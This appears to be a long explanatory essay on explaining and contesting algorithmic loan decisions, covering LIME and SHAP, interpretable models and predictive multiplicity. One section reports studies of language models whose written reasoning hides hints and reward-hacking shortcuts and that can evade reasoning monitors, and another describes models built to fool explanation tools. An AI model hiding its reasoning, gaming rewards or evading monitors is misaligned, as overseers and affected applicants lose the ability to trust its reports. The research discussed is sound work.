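| Method and setting | Employed | Career break | High debt | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, each difference cuts the weight to a third | +0.234 | −0.703 | −0.203 | −0.203 |
| LIME, all 16 combinations count equally | +0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
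| SHAP, compared with all 16 combinations | +0.109 | −0.349 | −0.099 | −0.099 |
| SHAP, compared with an approved applicant who differs from Ana only in having taken no break | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, compared with an approved applicant who has no job, a recent break, a guarantor and no high debt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

SHAP explains why Ana got this result and somebody else didn't, so the explanation depends on who that other person is. If Ana is compared with an approved applicant who also took a career break, her break gets a value of exactly zero. The calculation is correct, but it would seriously mislead Ana about the rule if it were all she saw.

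A developer looking for faults can try several settings and compare the results, but Ana gets only what the lender sends her. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this is usual when somebody demands an explanation. The provider and the recipient have opposing interests, and the provider chooses the method, its settings and the cases for comparison. Realistic models leave so much room for choice that the recipient can't show that an explanation convenient for the provider is the wrong one. They conclude that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for meeting legal duties of transparency.

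A regulator could limit this freedom by prescribing the method and the comparison group, which would stop a lender from choosing the last row of the table because it looked better. However, a lender that knows the method in advance can design its model around it.

### Models built to deceive the explainer

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated such a design. LIME and SHAP test the model on altered cases, and the design exploits the fact that many of these don't look like real people. Randomly changing the age on an application, for example, may produce a teenager with decades of work experience.

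Their deceptive model e has three parts: a biased model f that decides purely by race or gender, a harmless-looking model ψ that decides by some innocent feature, and a detector that the researchers trained on real records and altered copies until it could tell them apart. The combined model uses the biased model when a case x looks real, so that e(x) = f(x), and the harmless-looking one when x looks like a test, so that e(x) = ψ(x).

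One of their datasets holds 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model judged them only by gender, while the harmless one used a feature relating the loan to the applicant's income. LIME ranked the income feature first for 91% of the applicants held back for testing. SHAP did somewhat better, but the attack still moved gender out of its top rank for 85% of them. The researchers also tested a biased model that judged 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data only by race. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first in every case. For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's number for race from −0.42 to 0.

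The version of the attack that worked against LIME didn't work against SHAP. The version for SHAP sometimes misclassified real people as tests, so its output matched the biased model's for only 80% of the German applicants and 91% of the defendants. The attack on LIME needed a fairly accurate detector, but changing LIME's closeness weights didn't stop it.

Comparing approval rates for real men and women would also expose the model, since it is built to discriminate against real applicants. Researchers are looking for explanation methods that resist the attack, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

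When the provider of a LIME or SHAP explanation had a reason to hide something, an explanation that reveals no problem is weak evidence that there is none. This doesn't show that lenders actually build models that deceive these methods.

### What approximations are good for

Defenders of post-hoc methods argue that an imperfect explanation can still reveal a fault that nobody would otherwise have noticed. In the original paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The model classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

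The explanation didn't need to be exact to be useful here, because it gave the researchers a lead they could confirm by counting words. As in the pneumonia case, the test score had hidden the fault. Non-experts using LIME also identified which of two models would work better on new data, and improved a poor model by removing misleading words.

Anchors can also reveal faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that answers questions about pictures. For a photograph of a dog, one anchor was the word "What". The program answered "dog" to a series of questions beginning with that word, including one about a toenail in a flowchart.

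Recent critics do not reject this use of explanations. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, imagine an applicant who is refused a loan and learns from LIME that asking for a larger one would raise her chances. They treat this as a sign that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case, since common sense suggests the opposite, but they don't think it is enough to overturn the refusal.

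So the same method can be useful to a developer and nearly useless to Ana. A developer looking for faults can run the model as often as necessary and check any suspicion against the data, while Ana can do neither. A lender could reduce this difference by letting applicants or their advisers run the model on altered applications, though applicants might also use this to game the model.

### When a language model explains itself

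Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give reasons in ordinary sentences. A lender might give one Ana's file and ask for a recommendation with an explanation. Unlike LIME's numbers, this explanation comes from the system that made the recommendation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text can be part of how they reach the answer. Still, the text may omit something that affected the answer or include a reason that had no effect on it.

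In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

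The researchers then trained a model to get more answers right, hoping it would rely more on its reasoning and report it more fully. Mentions of the hints increased at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks where a shortcut earned full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the shortcut in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

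A loan file could contain similar hints, such as a branch manager's note on Ana's application saying "I'd turn this one down." A language model might follow the note and then write several sensible paragraphs about her debt. Every statement could be true, and Ana would have no way of knowing about the note.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the training run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts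 became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%.

Somebody reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably suppressed them. This was a small experiment that didn't feed into any product, and the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. A lender could accidentally cause something similar, for example by training a model to write refusal letters that attract few complaints.

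Google now avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this policy in the newsletter post *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that the finished model's reasoning is readable by default. He adds that the model can often get past a monitor when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This suggests that written reasoning is more dependable when the model needs it to solve the problem. Judging a short loan application is not a hard task for a current model, so the reasons it gives Ana may be less dependable.

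Some models can also change what their reasoning shows when told to. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but that nobody knew it at the time of release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

A lender can check a language model's reasons without trusting its explanation of them. Ana's lender could run her application perhaps twenty times with the career break and twenty times without it, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. If nearly all the recommendations were refusals with the break and approvals without it, the break mattered, even if the model's explanation mentioned only her debt.

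## Models that can be read directly

Post-hoc methods keep the opaque model and analyze it from outside. Ana's lender could instead use an interpretable model, whose computation a person can follow. The calculation that produced her refusal would then also be the explanation for it.

Rudin defines such models by constraints on their form. The learning algorithm must pick a formula that fits the past cases and also has a form that people can use, or that respects something they already know about the subject. One common constraint is sparsity, which means using few features or rules, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Another is monotonicity. A lender could require, for example, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. Constraints vary in strictness, and a model that satisfies only the income requirement may still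 be far too large to follow.

### Four kinds of interpretable model

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that fits decides the case. The lender's rule takes three lines:

1. If the applicant is employed and has had no recent career break, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a guarantor and no high debt, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

With this list, Ana could see that her career break ruled out the first line, and that her debt and lack of a guarantor ruled out the second. She could check whether the lender had recorded these facts correctly, and ask what counts as "recent" or "high". She could also object to the rule itself, and not just to her own refusal, because the first line treats parental leave like any other gap in employment. The list explains the decision completely but contains no justification, so she couldn't learn from it why career breaks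 count at all.

A decision tree for the lender's rule would first check employment, then check employed applicants for a recent career break. It would need the checks on guarantors and debt twice, once for unemployed applicants and once for employed applicants with a recent break. The tree would have six checks and seven end points, but would give the same decisions as the three-line list.

A scoring system gives each fact a small whole number of points. Rudin describes one called 2HELPS2B, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of a seizure from five findings worth 1 point each and one worth 2. A score of 1 means a risk of 11.9%, a score of 3 means 50%, and a score of 5 means 88.1%. These figures fit the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)). A learning algorithm chose the findings and their points, but a doctor can add up the score at the bedside. According to Rudin, the system shortened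 the monitoring of patients' brain activity by 63.6%.

A points system is a weighted sum, so it can't reproduce the lender's rule exactly. One such system gives 2 points for being employed, 2 for having had no recent career break, 1 for having a guarantor and 1 for not having high debt, and it approves anyone with at least 4. It agrees with the lender's rule on 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception is an applicant with no job, a recent career break, a guarantor and no high debt, whom the rule approves and the points system refuses. Ana has 2 points and could see that a guarantor and lower debt would bring her to 4.

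An additive model has a curve for each feature, and its score is the sum of the values read off those curves. An extra £1,000 of income can therefore change a poor applicant's score a lot and a rich applicant's hardly at all. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, conjecture that COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting rearrest, has this form. On their reconstruction, each extra year of age lowers the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then to 50, and by 0.021 after that. Ageing from 20 to 30 would therefore lower the score by 0.56, compared with 0.32 for ageing from 40 to 50.

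The best-known additive method is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which can also include tables for pairs of features. An EBM with one table for employment and career breaks and another for guarantors and debt could reproduce Ana's rule exactly.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models like these for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her argument has three premises:

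1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model completely. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. People affected by high-stakes decisions need explanations that do match the model.
3. Interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones.
4. So high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models whenever an accurate one is available.

The first premise is right about explanations that try to imitate the whole model. An explanation that is correct for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, and the person reading it doesn't know which group she is in. It can also give the right outcomes for the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that race raised them, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues reply that the formula wrongly assumed a straight-line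 effect of age, and that they could predict the scores about as well without race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so it could have stood in for them. Their reconstruction is also a guess, because the company behind COMPAS keeps the real formula secret.

But an explanation of one case can be incomplete without being false. "If you had not taken a recent career break, we would have approved your loan" is exactly true of the lender's model, though it leaves out most of the model. So the premise doesn't show that every post-hoc explanation is unfaithful.

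Rudin objects to such statements on different grounds, arguing that the smallest change may not be the easiest one for the applicant and that the lender can't know which change is easiest. She adds that decision-makers often have to combine a score with information the model lacks. A loan officer who learns that Ana's break was parental leave needs to know how much the break counted before correcting for it, which is a good reason to want the whole rule.

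### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example for the third premise comes from criminal justice. Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues, in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), describe an algorithm called CORELS, which looks for the rule list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If it is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is hard because there are an enormous number of possible lists, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking each one.

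The researchers used records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. A typical list was:

1. If the defendant is aged 18–20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
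4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Over ten rounds of testing on held-back records, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS, which uses 137 items of information, was right 66.0% of the time when the researchers counted medium and high scores as predictions of a new charge. The difference is much smaller than the variation between rounds.

Neither result is impressive. About 46% of the defendants faced a new charge, so predicting "no" every time would have been correct for about 54% of them. Both methods also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The rule list at least makes a likely cause visible, since it uses age and criminal history, and Black defendants in these records were younger and had longer criminal histories. People can argue about whether youth should count against a defendant.

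The comparison shows that a long questionnaire and a secret formula did not improve accuracy in one county. It is weaker evidence about complicated machine learning, because COMPAS isn't an example of it. According to its documentation, COMPAS uses a weighted sum of a few subtotals, and Rudin says the formula would be interpretable if the company published it. But she cites other studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones.

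Glenn Rodríguez's case shows the harm that the secrecy can do. A New York parole board denied him parole in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because he had a high COMPAS score. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), he found a mistake in one of the inputs, but without the weights he couldn't show what difference it made or persuade anyone to correct it. He returned the next year with the same faulty score, and this time the board released him. Rudin and colleagues conclude that a defendant needs to see the scoring method as well as the inputs.

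Mistakes like this are also more likely in a long form. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 137 entries has a 75% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for the three facts in the rule list.

### Accuracy on tables, text and images

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI contained a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart had no numbers on its axes and was not based on data. In actual comparisons, the relationship between accuracy and explainability varies with the kind of data.

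For tables of meaningful facts, such as a lender's records, simple models are usually almost as accurate as complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in 68,500 runs.

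Interpretable models now also compete with tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared one of these, TabICL, with other models on health survey data. On the study's performance measure, TabICL reached 0.8440, a leading method based on many decision trees 0.8439, and an EBM 0.8430. The researchers had decided beforehand that a shortfall of less than 0.005 wouldn't matter. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

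However, the interpretable models that match the best opaque ones are often large. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBMs had the best average rank of six methods on 40 datasets, narrowly ahead of two opaque ones. But the average EBM for the real-world datasets had 2,278 components. The study's own compact models, with around a hundred components, trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC on average. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome, such as a default, than to a random person without it. With a gap of 1.4 points, the compact model puts about one or two more of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

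Even a small gain in accuracy can matter to a lender. A bank that loses $700 on each default and makes 100,000 loans would save $350,000 if a better model prevented one more default in every 200 loans. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) argues that lenders face a trade-off between the two, because models that combine many decision trees tend to predict better than traditional logistic regression. Additive models may close much of that gap. In 2018 FICO, the credit-rating company, ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque credit model and explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and her team won a prize with an additive one.

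Being able to read a model can also improve its accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results exposed errors and false assumptions in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms would have.

The third premise is much weaker for text and images, where a single word or pixel means little by itself, so no short list of rules about pixels will recognise a bird. Rudin describes image networks that compare parts of a picture, such as a sparrow's throat, with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But a reader can see only that the network rated two throats as similar, not how it computed the rating.

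No readable equivalent of a whole large language model exists. If Ana's lender let a language model read her bank statements and decide, the lender could not act on Rudin's argument by switching to a readable model unless it changed the task. It could use the language model only to fill in the four features and leave the decision to the rule list. Ana could then check the four answers against her own papers, even though she couldn't follow how the language model reached them.

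### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation for why simple models do so well on tables starts from the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A limited number of past cases usually isn't enough to single out one model, so the set contains many different ones. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

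The points system for Ana's lender shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender now uses a neural network that follows the original rule exactly. The two models give different decisions only for applicants with no job, a recent career break, a guarantor and no high debt. If these people make up 1% of applicants, the accuracy of the two models can differ by at most one percentage point. Records of 500 past borrowers would include about five such people, far too few to show which model is better.

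Rudin offers this as a hypothesis. A large set may not contain a simple model, and even if it does, finding that model may take a lot of computation. If data is plentiful and the pattern is complicated, few models might perform nearly as well as the best one, and perhaps none of them would be simple.

She regards the variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find easiest to understand. An applicant might see it differently, because equally accurate models can produce different decisions for the same person (predictive multiplicity). If she is refused, she may wonder why the lender chose a model that led to her refusal.

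### Readable in what sense?

Critics object that "interpretable" covers several different things. Lipton distinguished three, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) also uses to classify its methods. A person can work through a whole decision tree if it is small. In an additive model, a person can at least inspect each part separately. With the nearest-neighbours method, only the procedure is simple. A lender using it might tell Ana that it looked up the five past borrowers most like her and that four of them had defaulted. She would understand this, but she would have no rule to object to and couldn't check the comparison without seeing other people's records.

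Billa and colleagues compared directly readable models on 216 datasets, but did not include opaque ones. Explainable boosting machines did best overall. For yes/no predictions, the ranking of the other methods varied so much between datasets that nothing about the data reliably predicted which method would do best, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train.

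Size is the more serious problem. Lipton's warning about very deep trees and very long rule lists also applies to sums of many rules, where each rule is readable but their combined effect is harder to see. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) makes this point about RuleFit, which takes rules from many trees and gives each a weight.

Rudin replies that applicants don't need to read the whole model. A lender could write its model as a list of conditions for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". Even if the list had hundreds of entries, the lender would need to show an applicant only one that she meets, and it would be a true and complete reason for refusing her. In Ana's case, "a recent career break and high debt" would be enough. This works well for an individual applicant, but a regulator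 who wants to know how the model treats parents would still have to read the whole list.

### Experiments with people

A readable model doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Only some participants saw the model's weights, and in most of the experiments the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

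People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely.

The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It also essentially disappeared in the fourth, when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

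The participants were laypeople judging house prices with one kind of model, so loan officers might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a lender's staff may not catch errors just because the rule is on the screen. Asking them to judge the application first, or flagging unusual cases, might work better.

Unlike the participants, Ana would be reading the rule to find out what went wrong in a case she knows well. The researchers also read the model this way. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and used that weight to design an apartment that the model would misprice.

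### Secret but simple

An interpretable model doesn't help Ana if the lender won't show it to her. Rudin admits that companies have a reason to refuse, since few customers would pay for three rules they could copy for free. Outsiders can also easily reconstruct a very simple secret model, which encourages companies to make their models more complicated than necessary.

Rudin argues that a well-designed rule rewards changes that make people better borrowers, in response to the objection lenders may raise that applicants would game a published rule. Paying off debt probably makes someone a better borrower. If waiting until a career break is no longer "recent" does not, it is hard to see why the break should count so heavily.

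She suggests two policies. The stricter one would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The second seems easier to enforce, although a company that wanted to keep its opaque model could put little effort into building an interpretable one.

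In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) go further for criminal cases, arguing that the government should have to justify any use of AI that lawyers, judges and jurors can't fully understand. They describe a program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, concerns about accuracy came to light and the office stopped using the program. They report that most judges have let the police and prosecutors keep using opaque tools.

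Even a published formula may leave a person unable to change the outcome. ProPublica reports that a Louisiana law lets a risk score called TIGER block early release for thousands of prisoners. The score depends on factors that prisoners cannot change and takes no account of their efforts at rehabilitation. A prisoner who had the formula could check for mistakes, but if there were none, he could object only to the rule itself.

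## What contestability is and what evidence can overturn a decision

Even if Ana could see the lender's whole rule, she would still need grounds to persuade somebody to reconsider the refusal. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding the revocation of a decision. They use "revocation" loosely, to include reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the decision procedure again.

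### Contesting, recourse and justification

If Ana asks what she should do to get a loan next time, she is asking for recourse. The lender could tell her to pay down her debt and find a guarantor, or to avoid career breaks. If she replies that her break was parental leave and should not have counted, she is contesting the refusal. She could also ask why the lender uses this model on anybody, which is a request for justification. (Huang and Grote reserve that word for the use of a model as a whole, while Tajouri and colleagues also apply it to single decisions.)

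Recourse means accepting the decision and trying to get a better one next time. Ana and the lender can be fairly friendly about this, since both would like her to become a borrower who repays. Contesting means challenging the decision already made, which puts their interests in conflict. The lender may lose money or face a lawsuit if Ana finds a mistake, so it has some reason to hide one. The burden of proof also shifts to her. Huang and Grote expect developers to show that a model is reliable, but a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself.

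Good advice on recourse can therefore be useless for contesting a decision. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains that such advice has to take account of what a person can do and how one change in her life affects another, neither of which is part of the model. It recommends that people who want to contest a decision get a separate explanation, on request, that closely reflects the model.

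Huang and Grote's definition is deliberately narrow. They contrast it with the broader definition of Alfrink and colleagues (2023), in which contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by ensuring that humans can intervene. Under the broader definition, a campaign to stop the lender from counting anybody's career breaks would be a form of contesting. Huang and Grote would class it as justification, because a regulator judging a whole model needs different information from an applicant disputing one refusal.

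That is a sensible reason, but the two can be hard to separate. If the lender accepts that parental leave should not have counted against Ana, it can hardly refuse the next parent on the same ground. People outside philosophy don't agree on a definition of contestability either. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found no consensus in public submissions on a discussion paper about AI, though most submissions wanted the same process as for human decisions, with an emphasis on review by a person.

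### Wrong by the lender's own standards

To contest a decision as mistaken, Ana needs some idea of what a correct one would have been. Freiesleben and colleagues take the standard from the decision-maker's own aims. Suppose the lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts some risk by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is above 70%. They then distinguish three decisions:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve Ana if she would in fact repay, and otherwise to refuse her.
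- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve her if more than 70% of people with her true feature values repay.
- The *actual* decision is to approve her if the model's estimate, calculated from the feature values on file, is above 70%.

Let y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if not. Let x be her true features, x̃ the recorded ones, p the true probability of repayment, p̂ the model's estimate of it, and τ the threshold. The normatively correct decision is y, where 1 means approve. The epistemically correct decision is 1 if p(x) > τ, and the actual decision is 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ.

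If 75% of people with Ana's features repay but the model estimates 60%, refusing her a loan is epistemically wrong. The refusal could still be normatively correct, by luck, if she will lose her job next year and default.

"Normatively" is a slightly unfortunate word here, because the definition doesn't require the lender's aims to be decent. Freiesleben and colleagues know this, but they leave moral objections aside because fairness researchers already discuss them widely. They also see an advantage in holding the lender to its own principles, since most such disputes end in negotiation rather than in court.

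They then arrange possible complaints in four levels, with the strongest at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what the person would actually do | Relevant facts the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her true features warrant | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
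| Somewhere contestability | Some case close to hers gets an epistemically wrong decision | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate for some close case is off | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

If the recorded data are correct, an epistemically wrong decision about Ana implies a wrong decision somewhere near her, since her own case counts as near. A wrong decision implies a wrong estimate. Neither implication holds in reverse. The top level, normative wrongness, is somewhat separate from the others, because refusing someone who would repay only after winning the lottery is normatively wrong but epistemically right.

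### What a strange explanation proves

People who expect explanations to help someone challenge a decision usually imagine an explanation so odd that the model must have made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues grant that the person's common sense is right and ask what follows.

A decision tree trained on records of 1,000 German loans refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Anyone who thinks that two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision can conclude that one of these decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the refusal.

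In their counterexample, each applicant has a rating between 0 and 1 that equals the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve those above 0.5. Its model has learned the wrong pattern and approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that a rating just above 0.25 would have been enough. She rightly thinks that such a small difference shouldn't matter. But only about a quarter of people with that rating repay, so the lender's mistake is approving them, and it could correct this by refusing them too.

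LIME proves even less. If it suggests that a larger loan would help, and its approximation is close enough, some of the model's estimates for similar applications must be wrong, but its decisions may all be right. For example, if the model estimates a probability of 90% when the true probability is 55%, a threshold of 50% still leads to the correct approval.

The example for anchors uses a simpler tree, which refused all 83 training cases with a long loan and a certain kind of checking-account status. Suppose that people with long loans and good savings should be approved. Ten of these 83 cases had good savings, so the tree was wrong to refuse them, but an applicant covered by the anchor may be one of the other 73. If she is one of the ten, she can prove that her refusal was wrong. But the proof comes from the rule about savings, which the lender would have to accept, and she could have made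 the same argument without seeing the anchor.

The trees were not good models. The one that favored the larger loan was right 68% of the time, but approving everyone would have done better, because 70% of the loans in the data were good. A competent lender's model might produce fewer oddities, but an oddity near Ana's case would still leave open whether the decision about her was wrong.

### When equally good models disagree

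Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The most technical is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same person. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), Black and colleagues call the result a "crisis of justifiability".

Suppose the lender trains 20 models by the same procedure, changing only choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, and all 20 do about equally well on test data. For Ana, 13 give a refusal and 7 an approval. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 13 of the 20 models are wrong about her, or 65%. If refusal is correct, 7 are wrong, or 35%. So a model picked at random is wrong about her at least 35% of the time, whichever decision is correct. The general formula for this lower bound is the smaller of the two shares:

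min(13/20, 7/20) = 0.35

The argument assumes that Ana's data are correct, that the lender's model is effectively a random pick, and that the lender has no good reason to think it better than the others. Someone also has to draw the 20 models without looking at her case, or either side could choose models that favor it.

Even if all this holds, the 35% describes the lender's procedure before it has picked a model, not the chance that Ana's refusal was wrong. By the time she complains, she knows that the lender's model refused her and that most of the others did too. If 19 models had approved her and only the lender's had refused, her complaint would look far stronger, but the formula would give 5%, because it takes the smaller share regardless of which side the lender's model is on. An honest report would tell an applicant both the share of models that approved her and the share that refused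 her.

The smaller share can also never exceed a half, so the bound alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. The German applicant arguably had better evidence. If the common-sense judgment about those two applications was right, exactly one of the decisions was wrong, and without further evidence the chance that it was the refusal is 50%. Freiesleben and colleagues rank that evidence below multiplicity. Multiplicity has the advantage of not depending on anybody's common sense, but both kinds of evidence give only a probability.

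Twenty models are also a small sample, so another random twenty could easily contain five or nine approvals. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the estimate also tends to be too low. If all possible models were split evenly, estimates from samples of 20 would average about 0.41 instead of 0.5.

A lender may not have to train thousands of models for each complaint, according to Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026). In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, they studied the same measure, which they call the conflict ratio, on artificial data in which both outcomes were equally likely for half the cases. When they trained 10,000 models on one fixed sample, the models disagreed far too little about those cases. When they trained only 200 models, each on a different random resample of the data, the disagreement was close to the correct level.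 Tests on US survey data also showed that varying the training data matters.

Deciding which models count as equally good is harder. In both of those experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues included any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. On the survey data, the best model was right about 78% of the time, so one that was right about 68% of the time qualified. A lender could fairly reply that it had good reason not to use that model. But models can still disagree under a stricter standard. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found a model for the COMPAS data that was 1% less accurate than the best one and gave different predictions for over 17% of people.

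Agreement among the 20 models, however, is weak evidence that a decision is correct. If none of them has a feature for the reason behind a career break, they may all make the same mistake about parents who took one.

The reason models disagree also matters. Suppose all 20 estimates of Ana's chance of repaying lie between 68% and 72%, and the threshold is 70%. The models then hardly disagree about her. For the imaginary bank that earns $300 on a good loan and loses $700 on a bad one, lending to her would earn an average of $20 at 72% and lose an average of $20 at 68%, so the bank could decide in her favor at almost no cost. If the estimates range from 30% to 95%, the data contain little about people like her, and the lender ought to find out more before deciding.

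*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites Creel and Hellman's view that isolated arbitrary decisions are not in themselves morally problematic. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) adds that some arbitrariness may even be needed in hiring, because people apply to several employers and one may accept an applicant another rejected. This also applies to loans if Ana has several lenders to choose from, but not to a welfare office, which has no competitors.

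Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that a person help decide cases with a lot of conflict. This seems a better use of the 35% than reversing the decision. The 35% is a good reason for somebody to look at Ana's file, but 13 models out of 20 are a poor argument for approving her.

### Mistakes in the record

A refusal based on wrong data is a simpler case. The lender may have an old employment status on file, a debt entered twice, or a court judgment against someone else with Ana's name. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if she can prove the true values, and the model would have approved her with them, the refusal should be overturned.

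The second condition matters because correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If a clerk recorded a career break that Ana never took, correcting the record makes her an employed applicant with no break, and the rule approves her. If the clerk wrongly recorded high debt, correcting it changes nothing, because she still has a break and no guarantor. So she needs to see her record and find out what the model would do with a corrected one. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the faulty COMPAS input, had no way to find this out. Running the model once more with the corrected input would have shown whether the mistake mattered, without revealing the formula.

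The formal argument assumes the model is epistemically correct, which no real model always is. But a lender that rejects the corrected result for that reason is questioning the model it uses on everyone else. Ana only needs the lender to treat her as it treats other people with the same facts.

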